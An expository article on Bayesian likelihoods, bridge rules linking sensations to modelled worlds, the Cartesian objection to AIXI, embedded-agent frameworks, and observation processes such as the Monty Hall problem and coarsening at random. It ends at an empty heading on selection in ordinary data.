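# Linking observations to possible worlds: likelihoods, their errors, and the assumption that all worlds are equally likely

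## Worlds, observations and likelihoods

An agent that cannot see the whole world at once can still learn about it by working out how probable its observations would be if the world were one way rather than another. People do this without noticing when they hear a fire alarm. Alarms are common in burning buildings and rare in others, so hearing one makes a fire more probable. The probability of an observation if the world is a particular way is called a *likelihood*. In Bayesian theories of learning, which represent beliefs as probabilities, observations change beliefs only through likelihoods.

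Nobody seriously disputes the mathematics. Thomas Bayes worked out the central case in an essay published in 1764, after his death. But the theorem needs likelihoods as inputs, and it does not correct bad ones. An agent may have the wrong likelihoods or none at all, and an agent with none may be tempted to assume that all worlds are equally likely.

A *world* here is one complete way things might be, at the level of detail that the agent models. That detail is limited because nobody can hold a whole universe in mind and check it for consistency. For a person who hears a siren in a hallway, "no fire, somebody cooking" may be complete enough. A *hypothesis* is a claim that is true in some worlds and false in others, so it may cover one world or many. The *prior* is the probability of a world or hypothesis before the agent takes the observation into account, and the *posterior* is its probability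 afterwards. The *likelihood*, P(o | w), is the probability of the observation o given the world w, treated as a function of w, with o fixed at what the agent actually observed.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule connects these quantities:

P(w | o) = P(o | w) × P(w) / P(o)

The denominator P(o) is the overall probability of the observation. Titelbaum (2024) shows that the agent can calculate it with the law of total probability, by multiplying each world's prior by its likelihood and adding the results. With two worlds, the agent then needs only two likelihoods and one prior, since the priors sum to 1.

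Suppose a fire has a prior of 0.01 on a given night. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is a fire and 0.02 if there is not. Then

P(fire | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.0293 ≈ 0.32

Counting nights gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 nights, 100 have a fire, and the alarm sounds on 95 of them. The other 9,900 have no fire, and the alarm sounds on 198 of those. So 95 of the 293 alarms are real. An alarm raises the probability of fire more than thirtyfold, but fires are rare enough that most alarms are still false.

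The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the posterior odds as the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*. The likelihood ratio of fire to no fire is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 47.5 to 99. The probability of fire is then 47.5 / (47.5 + 99), again about 0.32, and we don't need to calculate P(o) to get it.

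The odds form shows that only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. A detector that sounds with probability 0.475 in a fire and 0.01 otherwise would miss more than half of all fires, but its alarm would be exactly as strong evidence of a fire as the first detector's.

Ratios from several observations multiply. If a second detector with the same error rates also sounds, the odds become 47.5 × 47.5 to 99 and the probability of fire rises to about 0.96. This works only if the observations are independent within each world. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* emphasizes this condition with the example of a medical test, where a sick patient who gets one false negative is more likely than other sick patients to get another from the same kind of test. Similarly, if steam from one shower can set off both detectors, and the second always sounds when the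 first does, the second alarm leaves the probability at 0.32.

Multiplication also explains how evidence can overwhelm a strong prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a sufficient condition. If someone initially takes one hypothesis to be at most K times as probable as a rival, its posterior will fall below a small number ε if its likelihood is less than ε/K times the rival's. Take a sceptic who thinks "no fire" a thousand times as probable as "fire". A likelihood ratio of more than 100,000 to 1 in favour of fire is enough to bring "no fire" below 0.01. Three independent detectors that each favour fire by 47.5 to 1 provide this, since 47.5 cubed is about 107,000. A world in which the observation had probability zero gets a posterior of zero, and no later observation can raise it. Because these effects depend on the likelihoods, an agent with bad likelihoods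 can quickly become very confident for no good reason.

### Where a likelihood comes from

In easy cases the hypothesis itself fixes the likelihood, which is 1 if the hypothesis entails the observation and 0 if it rules the observation out. Scientific hypotheses often give the observation a chance somewhere in between. Titelbaum writes that something like the Principal Principle then applies, which says that one's confidence in an outcome should match its known chance. People with very different priors can agree on these likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) treats this as a large part of the theorem's value, because any remaining disagreement over an experiment must then be about priors.

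P(o | w) is shorthand. The opening of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* includes two further items in every likelihood: the conditions under which the agent made the observation, and auxiliary claims that connect the hypothesis to what the agent can detect. For example, a white cell count is evidence about whether a patient has some disorder only given a claim about how that disorder affects white cell counts. For a smoke alarm, the conditions include whether anyone has taken the battery out, and the auxiliary claims include how smoke affects the sensor. Changing either one changes the likelihood, even though the fire is the same.

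The agent also has to judge how likely the observation would be in each supposed world, setting aside the fact that it has already happened. Someone who has heard the alarm is certain that it sounded. If she used that certainty as the likelihood, it would be 1 in every world, and she could learn nothing from the alarm. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Partial information about an outcome can cause a similar problem, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* shows. An agent is about to see a coin toss and, supposing the coin is fair, gives heads a probability of 1/2. She also gives a probability of 1/2 to Jim being pleased with the result if the coin lands tails. A trustworthy friend then tells her that Jim will be pleased unless the coin lands heads. Conditioning on this raises her probability for heads, still supposing a fair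 coin, to 2/3. That is a reasonable degree of belief, but it no longer measures how likely heads is given only that the coin is fair, so it is the wrong number for testing whether the coin is fair.

### Likelihoods are not probabilities of worlds

In everyday English "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing, which has caused much confusion, but the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced "likelihood" as a technical term to resolve a different one. *What Did Fisher Mean by “Inverse Probability” in 1912–1922?* (Edwards, 1997) traces how he used the phrase "inverse probability" in several ways before defining "likelihood" in 1921 to make his meaning clear. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) admitted that his original argument for choosing the parameter value of greatest likelihood had relied on inverse probability, and he withdrew that justification.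 He argued that if one value of an unknown quantity would produce the observed sample three times as often as another, that does not make it three times as probable. He proposed to say instead that its likelihood is three times as great, and warned readers not to treat "likelihood" as a loose synonym for probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayes' theorem calls the term "likelihood" unfortunate but by now unavoidable. The encyclopedia's notes on inductive logic criticize the phrase "likelihood of the hypothesis" because the term describes how likely the hypothesis makes the evidence.

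An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much a likelihood and a posterior can differ. It concerns a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000. Of the people who died during that year, 57% were aged 75 or over, and of the people aged 75 or over, 8.2% died. If the hypothesis is "this person died" and the observation is "this person was 75 or over", the likelihood is 0.57 and the posterior is 0.082, so confusing them gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of seven.

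The probabilities of all the possible observations within one world add up to 1, but the likelihoods of a single observation across worlds need not. In a fire, the alarm sounds with probability 0.95 and stays silent with probability 0.05. The likelihoods of the alarm sounding add up to 0.95 + 0.02 = 0.97 across the two worlds, which is close to 1 only by accident. If a coin of unknown bias has landed heads once, the likelihood of any bias towards heads equals that bias, so the values 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 have likelihoods that add up to 1.8. Fisher concluded that likelihood has no absolute scale, though one can set the largest value to 1 for convenience and measure the rest against it.

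### Hypotheses that cover many worlds

"No fire" is not a single world. Somebody may be cooking, or not. Suppose that, when there is no fire, somebody is cooking with probability 0.1, and that the alarm then sounds with probability 0.11, against 0.01 when nobody is. The figure of 0.02 was an average all along:

P(alarm | no fire) = 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.02

The likelihood of a composite hypothesis, one that covers several worlds, is the average of the likelihoods of its worlds, weighted by the prior probability of each world within the hypothesis, so it depends on those priors. With the same detector in a building where somebody is cooking half the time, the likelihood of "no fire" is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.06, and an alarm raises the probability of fire to only about 0.14. Two people can agree about everything to do with the detector and still disagree about the likelihood of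 "no fire", because they have different estimates of how often people cook.

Some statisticians find that unwelcome, since everyone was supposed to be able to agree on the likelihoods. They may restrict the theory to hypotheses that fix the probability of the data completely, or replace the average with the largest likelihood of any of the worlds. *On the Empirical Adequacy of Composite Statistical Hypotheses* (1984) argues that the notion of likelihood is ambiguous for composite hypotheses. If the largest value were used, the likelihood of "no fire" would be 0.11, and the alarm would favour fire by a factor of 8.6 instead of 47.5. But the probability calculus requires the average in Bayes' rule, and any other number gives a posterior that does not follow from the agent's own beliefs.

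The hardest composite hypothesis to assess is "none of the above". A doctor can list disorders and work out how probable the test results are under each, but the list may leave out a disease that nobody has identified. The likelihood of "some disease not on the list" is an average over worlds that the doctor cannot describe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on inductive logic observes that almost nobody can ever calculate such a likelihood. The doctor can still calculate a disorder's posterior probability relative to the list, which is an upper bound on its real posterior probability. If this figure is close to 0, the disorder is improbable, but a figure close to 1 means only that the disorder is much more probable than the others on the list.

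### Measuring how far apart two predictions are

Likelihood ratios compare worlds after one observation. To ask how well a set of probabilities will do over many observations, one needs an average, and the standard one is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. It is the average log-probability lost by predicting with one distribution when another is true. For an observation with two outcomes, where the first has true probability p and the agent gives it probability q, the formula is

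D(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the agent gives probability zero to something that can happen.

If the alarm's true false-alarm rate is 0.05 and the agent believes it is 0.02, the divergence is small, about 0.016 per night. The divergences between the two worlds are much larger. If there is a fire and someone predicts the alarm as though there were none, the divergence D(0.95 ‖ 0.02) is about 3.5. This is also how far an independent detector reading moves the log odds towards fire, on average, when there is a fire. If there is no fire and someone predicts the alarm as though there were one, D(0.02 ‖ 0.95) is about 2.8. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

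### Three meanings of "equally likely"

A person who says that all worlds are equally likely could mean any of several things, and they have different consequences.

| Name | What is equal | In the fire example | One consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat likelihood | The actual observation has the same probability in every world | The alarm sounds with probability 0.3, fire or no fire | The posterior equals the prior |
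| Equal prior | Every world in a chosen list has the same probability beforehand | Fire and no fire both start at 0.5 | The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so an alarm makes the probability of fire 0.98 |
| Noise model | Under one hypothesis, every possible observation has the same probability | A broken siren sounds or stays silent with probability 0.5 each | The hypothesis loses ground to any rival under which the actual observation had probability above 0.5 |

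Likelihoods can be laid out in a grid with a row for each world and a column for each possible observation, where each cell holds the probability of that observation in that world. A flat likelihood is a column whose cells all hold the same number, and a noise model is a row whose cells do. An equal prior gives every row the same weight before any observation is made, and these weights are not part of the grid.

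If the likelihood is flat, the agent learns nothing, because every likelihood ratio is 1. With an equal prior, the agent can still learn from the alarm, though an equal prior over a sufficiently detailed list of worlds can block learning too. People have long confused these meanings of "equally likely". Fisher objected that users of inverse probability treated the ratio of two likelihoods as the ratio of two posteriors, which is correct only if the priors are equal, and they had given no reason to think the priors were equal.

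From here on, "likelihood" means only the probability of the actual observation given a world or hypothesis. We describe worlds themselves as more or less probable, whether before or after the observation.

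## Rules that connect sensations to a modelled world

The likelihood P(o | w) relates an observation to a world, but the two are described in different terms. A model of a burning building might give the position of every atom in it, including those of the alarm and of a woman upstairs, but it would not list any sounds. To work out how probable it is that she hears ringing, the woman needs a further rule, perhaps that she hears ringing whenever certain cells in her brain fire. A rule that links sensations to states of the modelled world is called a *bridge rule*. An agent that is unsure of the rule can assign probabilities to several candidates, called *bridge hypotheses*, and update those probabilities.

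### Cai's colours

Rob Bensinger's example from 2013 is small enough to work through completely. An imaginary agent called Cai sees a series of colours, each of them cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M). So far it has seen

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

and it has to predict the next four. Cai assumes that it lives in a closed grid of three tiles by three. Each tile is white, grey or black, and the shades change from one moment to the next according to fixed laws, under which a tile can affect only the tiles that share an edge with it. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the centre, so it can sense only its four neighbours. It supposes that each group of four colours reports on them in the order south, west, north, east.

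All this still does not predict any colour, because the grid contains only white, grey and black tiles. Renaming the tiles "cyan", "yellow" and "magenta" would not help, because "the northern tile is cyan" and "Cai sees cyan" are claims that could each be true without the other.

Hypothesis A has the plainest possible bridge. Black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta, whatever their direction. Its physics is more complicated:

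- When a grey tile and a white tile are next to each other, the grey one turns white and the white one turns grey. But a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey tile on the opposite side turns black.
- A black tile between two white tiles turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. (This exception keeps Cai itself black.)

Hypothesis B's only law is that neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades. But its bridge is more complicated. It matches A's except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as though it were black.

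The table follows both hypotheses through the data and one step beyond. The bottom row of the grid is black throughout.

| Moment | Colours | Top row in A | West, east in A | Top row in B | West, east in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | white, white, white | white, grey | white, white, white | white, grey |
| 2 | CYYY | white, white, grey | white, white | white, white, grey | white, white |
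| 3 | CYCM | white, black, white | white, grey | white, grey, white | white, grey |
| 4 | CYYY | white, white, grey | white, white | grey, white, grey | white, white |
| 5 | A predicts CYCM, B predicts CMCM | white, black, white | white, grey | white, grey, white | grey, grey |

Hypotheses A and B diverge at moment 3, when Cai sees cyan to the north. In A, the northern tile has turned black. In B, it has turned grey and only looks black. In B, the grey then spreads to the north-west corner, where Cai cannot see it, and reaches the western tile at moment 5. The mistake about the bridge has led to a mistake about the world, and then to a wrong prediction about the western tile, which Cai can see clearly.

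The sixteen colours have a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Until the fifth group arrives, any preference for one hypothesis over the other can come only from the prior.

### A prior for physics and bridge together

One natural prior penalizes complexity in both parts of a hypothesis:

P(physics, bridge) ∝ 2^−(bits of physics + bits of bridge)

The number of bits is the length of the shortest description of each part in some fixed language. Suppose, purely for illustration, that A's physics takes 10 bits and its bridge 3, while B's physics takes 4 bits and its bridge 9. Both add up to 13 bits, so each hypothesis gets a weight of 2^−13, or 1/8192, and they tie. One extra bit in either part of A would halve its weight and make B twice as probable. (Why simpler hypotheses should be more probable at all is part of the problem of induction.)

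The tie between A and B depends on penalizing physical and bridge bits equally. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger's follow-up, warns that a designer who draws a permanent line between physical and bridge hypotheses may get their relative penalties wrong. B would be 64 times as probable as A if bridge bits carried no penalty, and A would be 64 times as probable as B if their penalty were doubled.

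Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, reached much the same rule by asking how to compare theories in physics. He treats a complete theory as a pair of programs. The first generates a universe as a string of bits, and the second extracts from that string what one observer sees. He chooses the pair with the smallest total length among those that reproduce all the observations so far.

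Hutter's comparison of two models of the heavens has the same structure as Cai's problem. Astronomical tables from 1600 record positions as seen from Earth. A geocentric model describes these more or less directly, so its observer program can be short. A heliocentric model has simpler physics, but its observer program has to convert positions relative to the Sun into positions relative to the Earth. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better only if its physics saved more bits than the conversion added. The geocentric model is in fact less accurate, so Hutter adds the length of a list of the bits it gets wrong to its total.

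The rule extends to theories that involve chance. Hutter writes the likelihood of an observation o in a universe u as S(o | u), which the bridge supplies. If a theory assigns probabilities to many universes, its probability for o, P(o), is the average of these likelihoods weighted by the universes' probabilities, as with "no fire" earlier. Hutter adds the number of bits needed to encode the data, |log₂ P(o)|, to the lengths of the two programs. The pair with the smallest total is also the pair with the highest posterior under the prior above.

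### Bridges that do too much or too little

A sufficiently complicated bridge makes any world fit the data. Suppose the tiles around Cai are all white and never change, and the bridge just lists the sixteen colours in order, starting with cyan, yellow, yellow. This pair fits the data perfectly, but the same list would also fit a universe that consisted of a single apricot. The list takes about 25 bits, so even if the unchanging grid took no bits to describe, the pair would be more than 5,000 times less probable than A or B. Each further group of four colours would make it another 81 times less probable relative to a hypothesis that kept predicting correctly. The pair is also useless for prediction, because all 81 ways of continuing the list by four colours are equally long.

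Hutter's most extreme case works the same way. Writing the counting numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) produces an infinite string that contains every finite string, including a perfect description of our universe if a finite one exists. A very short program can print this infinite string, but the observer program has to specify where the description is, which takes about as many bits as the description itself. Hutter says that without the location, this is closer to a theory of nothing than a theory of everything. Finding an observer within an ordinary universe takes few bits by comparison. He estimates 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among the planets, and 33 for one person.

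An agent that insists on a very simple bridge makes the opposite mistake. The simplest bridge is that the agent sees everything that exists, exactly as it is. Cai's world would then consist of patches of cyan, yellow and magenta that appear one after another. For a sequence of sixteen colours, this may well be the shortest account, since after the first group, CYYY and CYCM alternate. The same bridge does much worse with richer data. When a woman turns her head, everything in her visual field shifts at once. A physics of coloured patches needs a complicated law to explain this, whereas a physics of lasting objects needs only a bridge that depends on where her eyes are pointing. If she penalises complex bridges too heavily, she will keep the patches and conclude that the world is a copy of her sensations.

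### The Duhem-Quine problem

Philosophers of science knew of a closely related problem long before anyone wrote about bridge hypotheses. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because the hypothesis predicts a result only together with other assumptions. If the prediction fails, we can infer that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. W. V. Quine extended the argument in 1951 from physics to our beliefs as a whole.

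In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not where Newton's laws predicted. But the prediction also assumed that no undiscovered planet was pulling on Uranus. An astronomer might have given Newton's laws a prior of 0.9 and this assumption an independent prior of 0.6. If the observed orbit was impossible when both were true and had probability 0.1 in each of the other three cases, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of Newton's laws to about 0.78 and that of the assumption to about 0.13. The assumption was in fact false, and astronomers found the planet, Neptune, in 1846. They also proposed an undiscovered planet to explain a slight error in Mercury's predicted orbit, but nobody ever found one. General relativity, which replaced Newton's laws, eventually explained the error.

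So Bayes' rule divides the blame for a failed prediction according to the priors, and people with different priors can respond to the same failure differently. A bridge rule is one of these auxiliary assumptions. B's claim about grey tiles to the north could equally be the claim that Cai's northern sensor is faulty.

A bridge rule differs from an assumption such as "no undiscovered planet", which is a claim about the world in the same terms as the theory and which astronomers can check by looking. A bridge rule connects a state of the modelled world to a sensation, which lies outside that world. An agent can add its telescope, eyes and nerves to the model, so that the rule starts closer to the sensation, but it still has to connect some modelled state to the sensation. Hutter stops at the bits that a camera records, and assumes only that people can agree whether two finite strings of bits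 are the same.

The boundary between the model and the bridge may seem arbitrary. If somebody holds a magnifying glass in front of a camera and the picture turns upside down, the agent can treat the glass as an object in the world or as part of its bridge. The same is true of a lens inside the camera. I don't think the choice matters much if the agent penalises each bit of the model and each bit of the bridge equally, because moving the glass from one to the other leaves the total penalty roughly unchanged. If the penalties differ, the agent can make a hypothesis more probable just by relabelling part of it.

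### The Cartesian objection to AIXI

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits using a method that no real computer could carry out. The method considers every program that could produce such a sequence, gives each a prior that halves with every additional bit of length, and discards the programs that the data contradict. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealized agent that uses this method. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes in AIXI's actions and returns observations and rewards, and AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

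Neither has bridge hypotheses. Both assume that the program's output is what the agent senses. Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* calls this assumption a bridge axiom, meaning a bridge rule that no evidence can change. In the dialogue, Xia defends AIXI. Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, objects that AIXI can consider any computable source for its sensations but not which part of that source is AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept this description. They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body, and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing the game is simulating him.

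The standard illustration is an AIXI-like robot that drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. It may have an excellent model of its casing and circuits, but all its data come from times when it was working. Rob argues that a program in which the data stop after the anvil falls needs extra instructions for stopping, and these don't improve its fit to the past data. A shorter program fits the same data and goes on producing sensations, so AIXI predicts more sensations.

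The objection also has a mathematical part. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities some program can approximate ever more closely from below, and AIXI itself can't be approximated this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that if the environment contains another agent running AIXI, the true environment is not among AIXI's hypotheses. AIXItl, a computable version, has a similar problem because it considers only programs up to a certain size and is itself larger than that.

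### Whether the bridge has to be explicit

Defenders reply that AIXI's programs can contain bridge rules. The shortest program that reproduces a camera's output may well simulate a world and then output what the camera would record at a certain place in it. This combines Hutter's two programs into one, with a length roughly equal to their sum, so the prior already trades off the complexity of the physics against that of the bridge. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter reports that Hutter expects it not to matter in practice, because the agent would see its own body through its camera, as a person sees her own hand writing, and would form a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions.

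This seems right about the outside world, where AIXI could solve Cai's problem without a separate list of bridge hypotheses. It is less convincing about the agent's own destruction, because the part of the program that reads the camera then has no camera to read. The program might stop, print zeros for ever, or report whatever now occupies the camera's place. All of these fit the past equally well, and the prior gives the most weight to the shortest. Another commenter points out that AIXI's hypotheses already include programs that run for ever without further output, and that such a program could sometimes be the most plausible one. Someone else imagines an AIXI spread over several machines, which could learn from losing one machine that it can no longer see or act there. In reply to a similar suggestion, Rob says that some people accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but still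 expect the mind to survive the brain's complete destruction.

Xia also argues that if a better method of induction is a computable program, AIXI already has it among its hypotheses and will come to rely on it if it predicts better. Rob replies that having a good program is not enough, because AIXI will follow it only after it has predicted past sensations better than the others, and shorter programs can match it on all of those sensations and still make wrong predictions about damage to the agent. Who is right depends on which programs are shortest, which neither side calculates. Rob concedes that nobody has shown that a prior over simple worlds and simple bridges would do better.

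A more radical reply is that bridges are only a convenience, and it is true that a bridge need not be a separate component. Cai could write A and B as programs that output colours directly, with no tiles in them, and their predictions would be identical. But such programs would still assign probabilities to sensations, so they would contain whatever the bridge contributed to those probabilities, merged with everything else. Keeping the bridge separate also makes some predictions easier. Rob points out that he can work out what a new drug might do to him by watching its effects on other people's brains and then applying the bridge he already accepts for his own. This would be harder if he had only merged predictions of his own sensations.

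*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* defends a fairly weak version of the claim that bridges are necessary. An agent that learns needs something that updates its beliefs and something that gets updated, and these do different jobs even if both are patterns in the same hardware. Without a link between them, Cai would collect its colours and then discard them. Bensinger knows of only one framework that might avoid the need for a bridge, *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows it never updates its probabilities for worlds, so it doesn't need a bridge to calculate P(w | o). It considers what would happen in a set of possible worlds if its decision procedure gave a certain output for a certain input, then picks the best overall plan. But it still has to work out which physical processes carry out its decision procedure, and its plans are still rules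 for going from inputs to actions. The theory seems to me to replace the bridge problem with another that is about as hard.

### Putting the agent into its own model

Later work has tried to build agents whose hypotheses can include the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct change to AIXI, joint AIXI, which predicts actions and sensations as one sequence so that the same rules can explain both. They show that it can fail even when each sensation copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct sensations shrinks towards zero. When they rescale its probabilities to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment in its class. The negative result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so they leave open how it would behave in practice.

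Wyeth and Hutter are more enthusiastic about *reflective AIXI*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It gives the programs in the agent's hypotheses access to an oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that use the oracle themselves. This puts the agent and its possible environments on the same level of computability, so its hypotheses can include environments that contain similar agents. Its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and treated the agent as just some of the bits in the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

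*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives the most direct formal treatment of bridges. Its hypotheses jointly describe physical states and the results of computations, and different hypotheses may describe the physical states in entirely different terms. An operation called the *bridge transform* takes such a hypothesis and works out, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running. The agent is itself a computation, so it can use the result to find itself in the universe.

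Ordinary probabilities are not enough for this. If an agent is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, the question of whether the universe is computing 2 + 2 has no useful content, and with a single probability distribution the transform implies more or less that every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use *infra-Bayesianism*, which represents some uncertainty by a set of probability distributions rather than one. The theory constrains an agent's values through the monotonicity principle, under which an agent cannot, roughly, prefer that a computation not be run. Someone who wants less suffering seems to have that preference. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered the theory her best guess about how an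 agent should reason about a world that it is part of.

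## How an observation came to be made

An agent can have the right bridge rule and hear every word correctly but still misjudge its evidence. When somebody tells it something true, it observes that the report arrived, and that observation can support quite different conclusions from the fact reported. Suppose a restaurant's website quotes a customer who loved the food. The quotation is weak evidence that the food is good, because the owner chose it and almost any restaurant has at least one happy customer. The same words would be a good sign if a friend had heard them from a customer picked at random. The likelihood of a report depends on the *observation process*, which is the procedure that determines what the agent observes in each world, including any selection of what reaches the agent.

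### The Monty Hall problem

A contestant on a game show faces three closed doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The prior probability that the car is behind any given door is 1/3. The contestant picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is. He opens door 3, shows her a goat, and offers to let her switch to door 2.

It is tempting to cross out door 3 and rescale the other two probabilities to 1/2 each, which would make switching pointless. But the rules say that the host must open a door that the contestant did not pick and that hides a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 3, he can't. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and we can suppose that he opens door 3 with probability q. The likelihoods of what she saw are therefore q, 1 and 0 for doors 1, 2 and 3. The priors are equal, so they cancel:

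P(car behind door 1 | host opens door 3) = q / (q + 1 + 0) = q / (1 + q)

The contestant sees the same goat behind door 3 whichever rule the host follows, but the probabilities depend on the rule. If he tosses a fair coin when he has a choice, q is 1/2, door 1 keeps its probability of 1/3, and switching to door 2 doubles her chance of winning to 2/3. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, q is 1 and each remaining door has probability 1/2. If he opens door 3 only when he must, q is 0 and the car is certainly behind door 2.

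When he opens door 2 instead, door 1 has probability (1 − q)/(2 − q). He opens door 3 in (1 + q)/3 of all games and door 2 in the rest. Weighted by these frequencies, the two posteriors for door 1 average 1/3 for every q, so a contestant who always switches wins two games in three. Switching never lowers her chance in a single game either, because neither posterior exceeds 1/2.

Now suppose the host has forgotten where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 at random, and happens to reveal a goat behind door 3. The probability of this is 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and also 1/2 if it is behind door 2. It is now correct to cross out door 3 and treat the other two doors as equally likely, so switching gains her nothing. She learns the same fact about door 3 as before, but the conclusion changes because the host chose which door to open in a different way.

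### Naive and sophisticated spaces

In a related puzzle, a jailer is going to execute two of three prisoners, a, b and c. Prisoner a gives himself a 2/3 chance of execution. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, which the jailer can always do. If he hears "b" and rules out the world in which b survives, his estimate falls to 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 if he hears "c", so he could have lowered his estimate without asking. But an agent's possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the reports that lead to them, must average to its prior, so the two answers can't both lower his estimate.

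The fault lies in the list of possibilities and not in conditioning itself, according to Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*. A *naive space* lists only the worlds, such as the three places where the car could be. A *sophisticated space* lists each world together with each report that the agent might receive in it. For Monty Hall, it has four members:

| Car is behind | Host opens | Probability |
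|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | (1 − q)/3 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | q/3 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 |

When the host opens door 3, the contestant should cross out both rows in which he opens door 2. Rescaling the remaining rows gives a probability of q/(1 + q) that the car is behind door 1. In the naive space she crosses out only door 3, and she cannot represent the possibility that the host might have opened door 2 with the car behind door 1.

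A sophisticated space requires details we may not have, such as how the jailer in the story of the three prisoners chooses a name when b and c will both die. The space may also be enormous. With 100 people who may or may not have a disease, there are already 2^100 worlds before the reports are included. It would therefore be useful to know when the naive space gives the right answer.

### Coarsening at random

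Statisticians have known the condition since 1991, when Heitjan and Rubin published it, and they call it *coarsening at random*. Suppose the agent receives a true report that the world is somewhere in a set U. The report is "coarse" because it usually leaves several worlds open. The condition is that the report was equally probable in all of them:

P(report U | w) = P(report U | w′) for all worlds w and w′ in U with non-zero priors

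If this common probability is c, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | report U) = c × P(w) / (c × P(U)) = P(w) / P(U)

The c cancels, leaving the original probability of w, rescaled so that the probabilities of the worlds in U add up to 1. If the report were more probable in some of these worlds than in others, there would be no common factor to cancel. So anyone who crosses out the excluded worlds and rescales the rest assumes, knowingly or not, that the likelihood is the same in all the remaining worlds.

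In the Monty Hall problem, the condition holds for the opening of door 3 only if q is 1. But then the host opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so the condition fails for door 2. Grünwald and Halpern show that this happens whenever there are only two possible reports and they overlap. A world that fits only one report always produces that report. For the condition to hold for that report, worlds that fit both must always produce it too. They then never produce the other report, so the condition fails for the other, which is always produced in worlds that fit only it. The condition can hold for both reports only if the probability that both are true is 0 or 1.

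It is guaranteed to hold only when no two possible reports overlap, because each world can then produce only one. The readings of a voltmeter that rounds up to the next millivolt don't overlap, and neither do honest answers to a yes-or-no question. Suppose a mother has two children, and each is equally likely to be a boy or a girl. If someone asks whether she has at least one boy and she says yes, crossing out "two girls" leaves three equally probable families, and the probability of two boys is 1/3. If she instead picks one of her children at random and mentions that he is a boy, this also shows that she has at least one boy, but the probability of two boys is now 1/2, because she was certain to mention a boy if she had two and had only an even chance if she had one of each.

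The condition sometimes holds for overlapping reports too. Suppose Monty opens a door with a goat *before* the contestant has chosen, and tosses a coin to decide which. Wherever the car is, he opens each of the other doors with probability 1/2, so she can safely cross out the open door. Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure that generates every case in which the condition holds and no others. An experimenter picks a sensor without regard to the world and reads it. She may discard some readings and start again, as long as the overall chance of discarding is the same in every world.

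Monty could follow this procedure by picking one of the three doors at random, looking behind it, and discarding that pick for a new one if he sees the car. He would discard his first pick with probability 1/3 wherever the car was. But once the contestant has claimed door 1, Monty picks only between doors 2 and 3. He then never discards his first pick if the car is behind door 1, and discards it half the time if the car is behind door 2 or 3. Discarding is now more common in some worlds than in others, so the condition fails.

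### Selection in ordinary data

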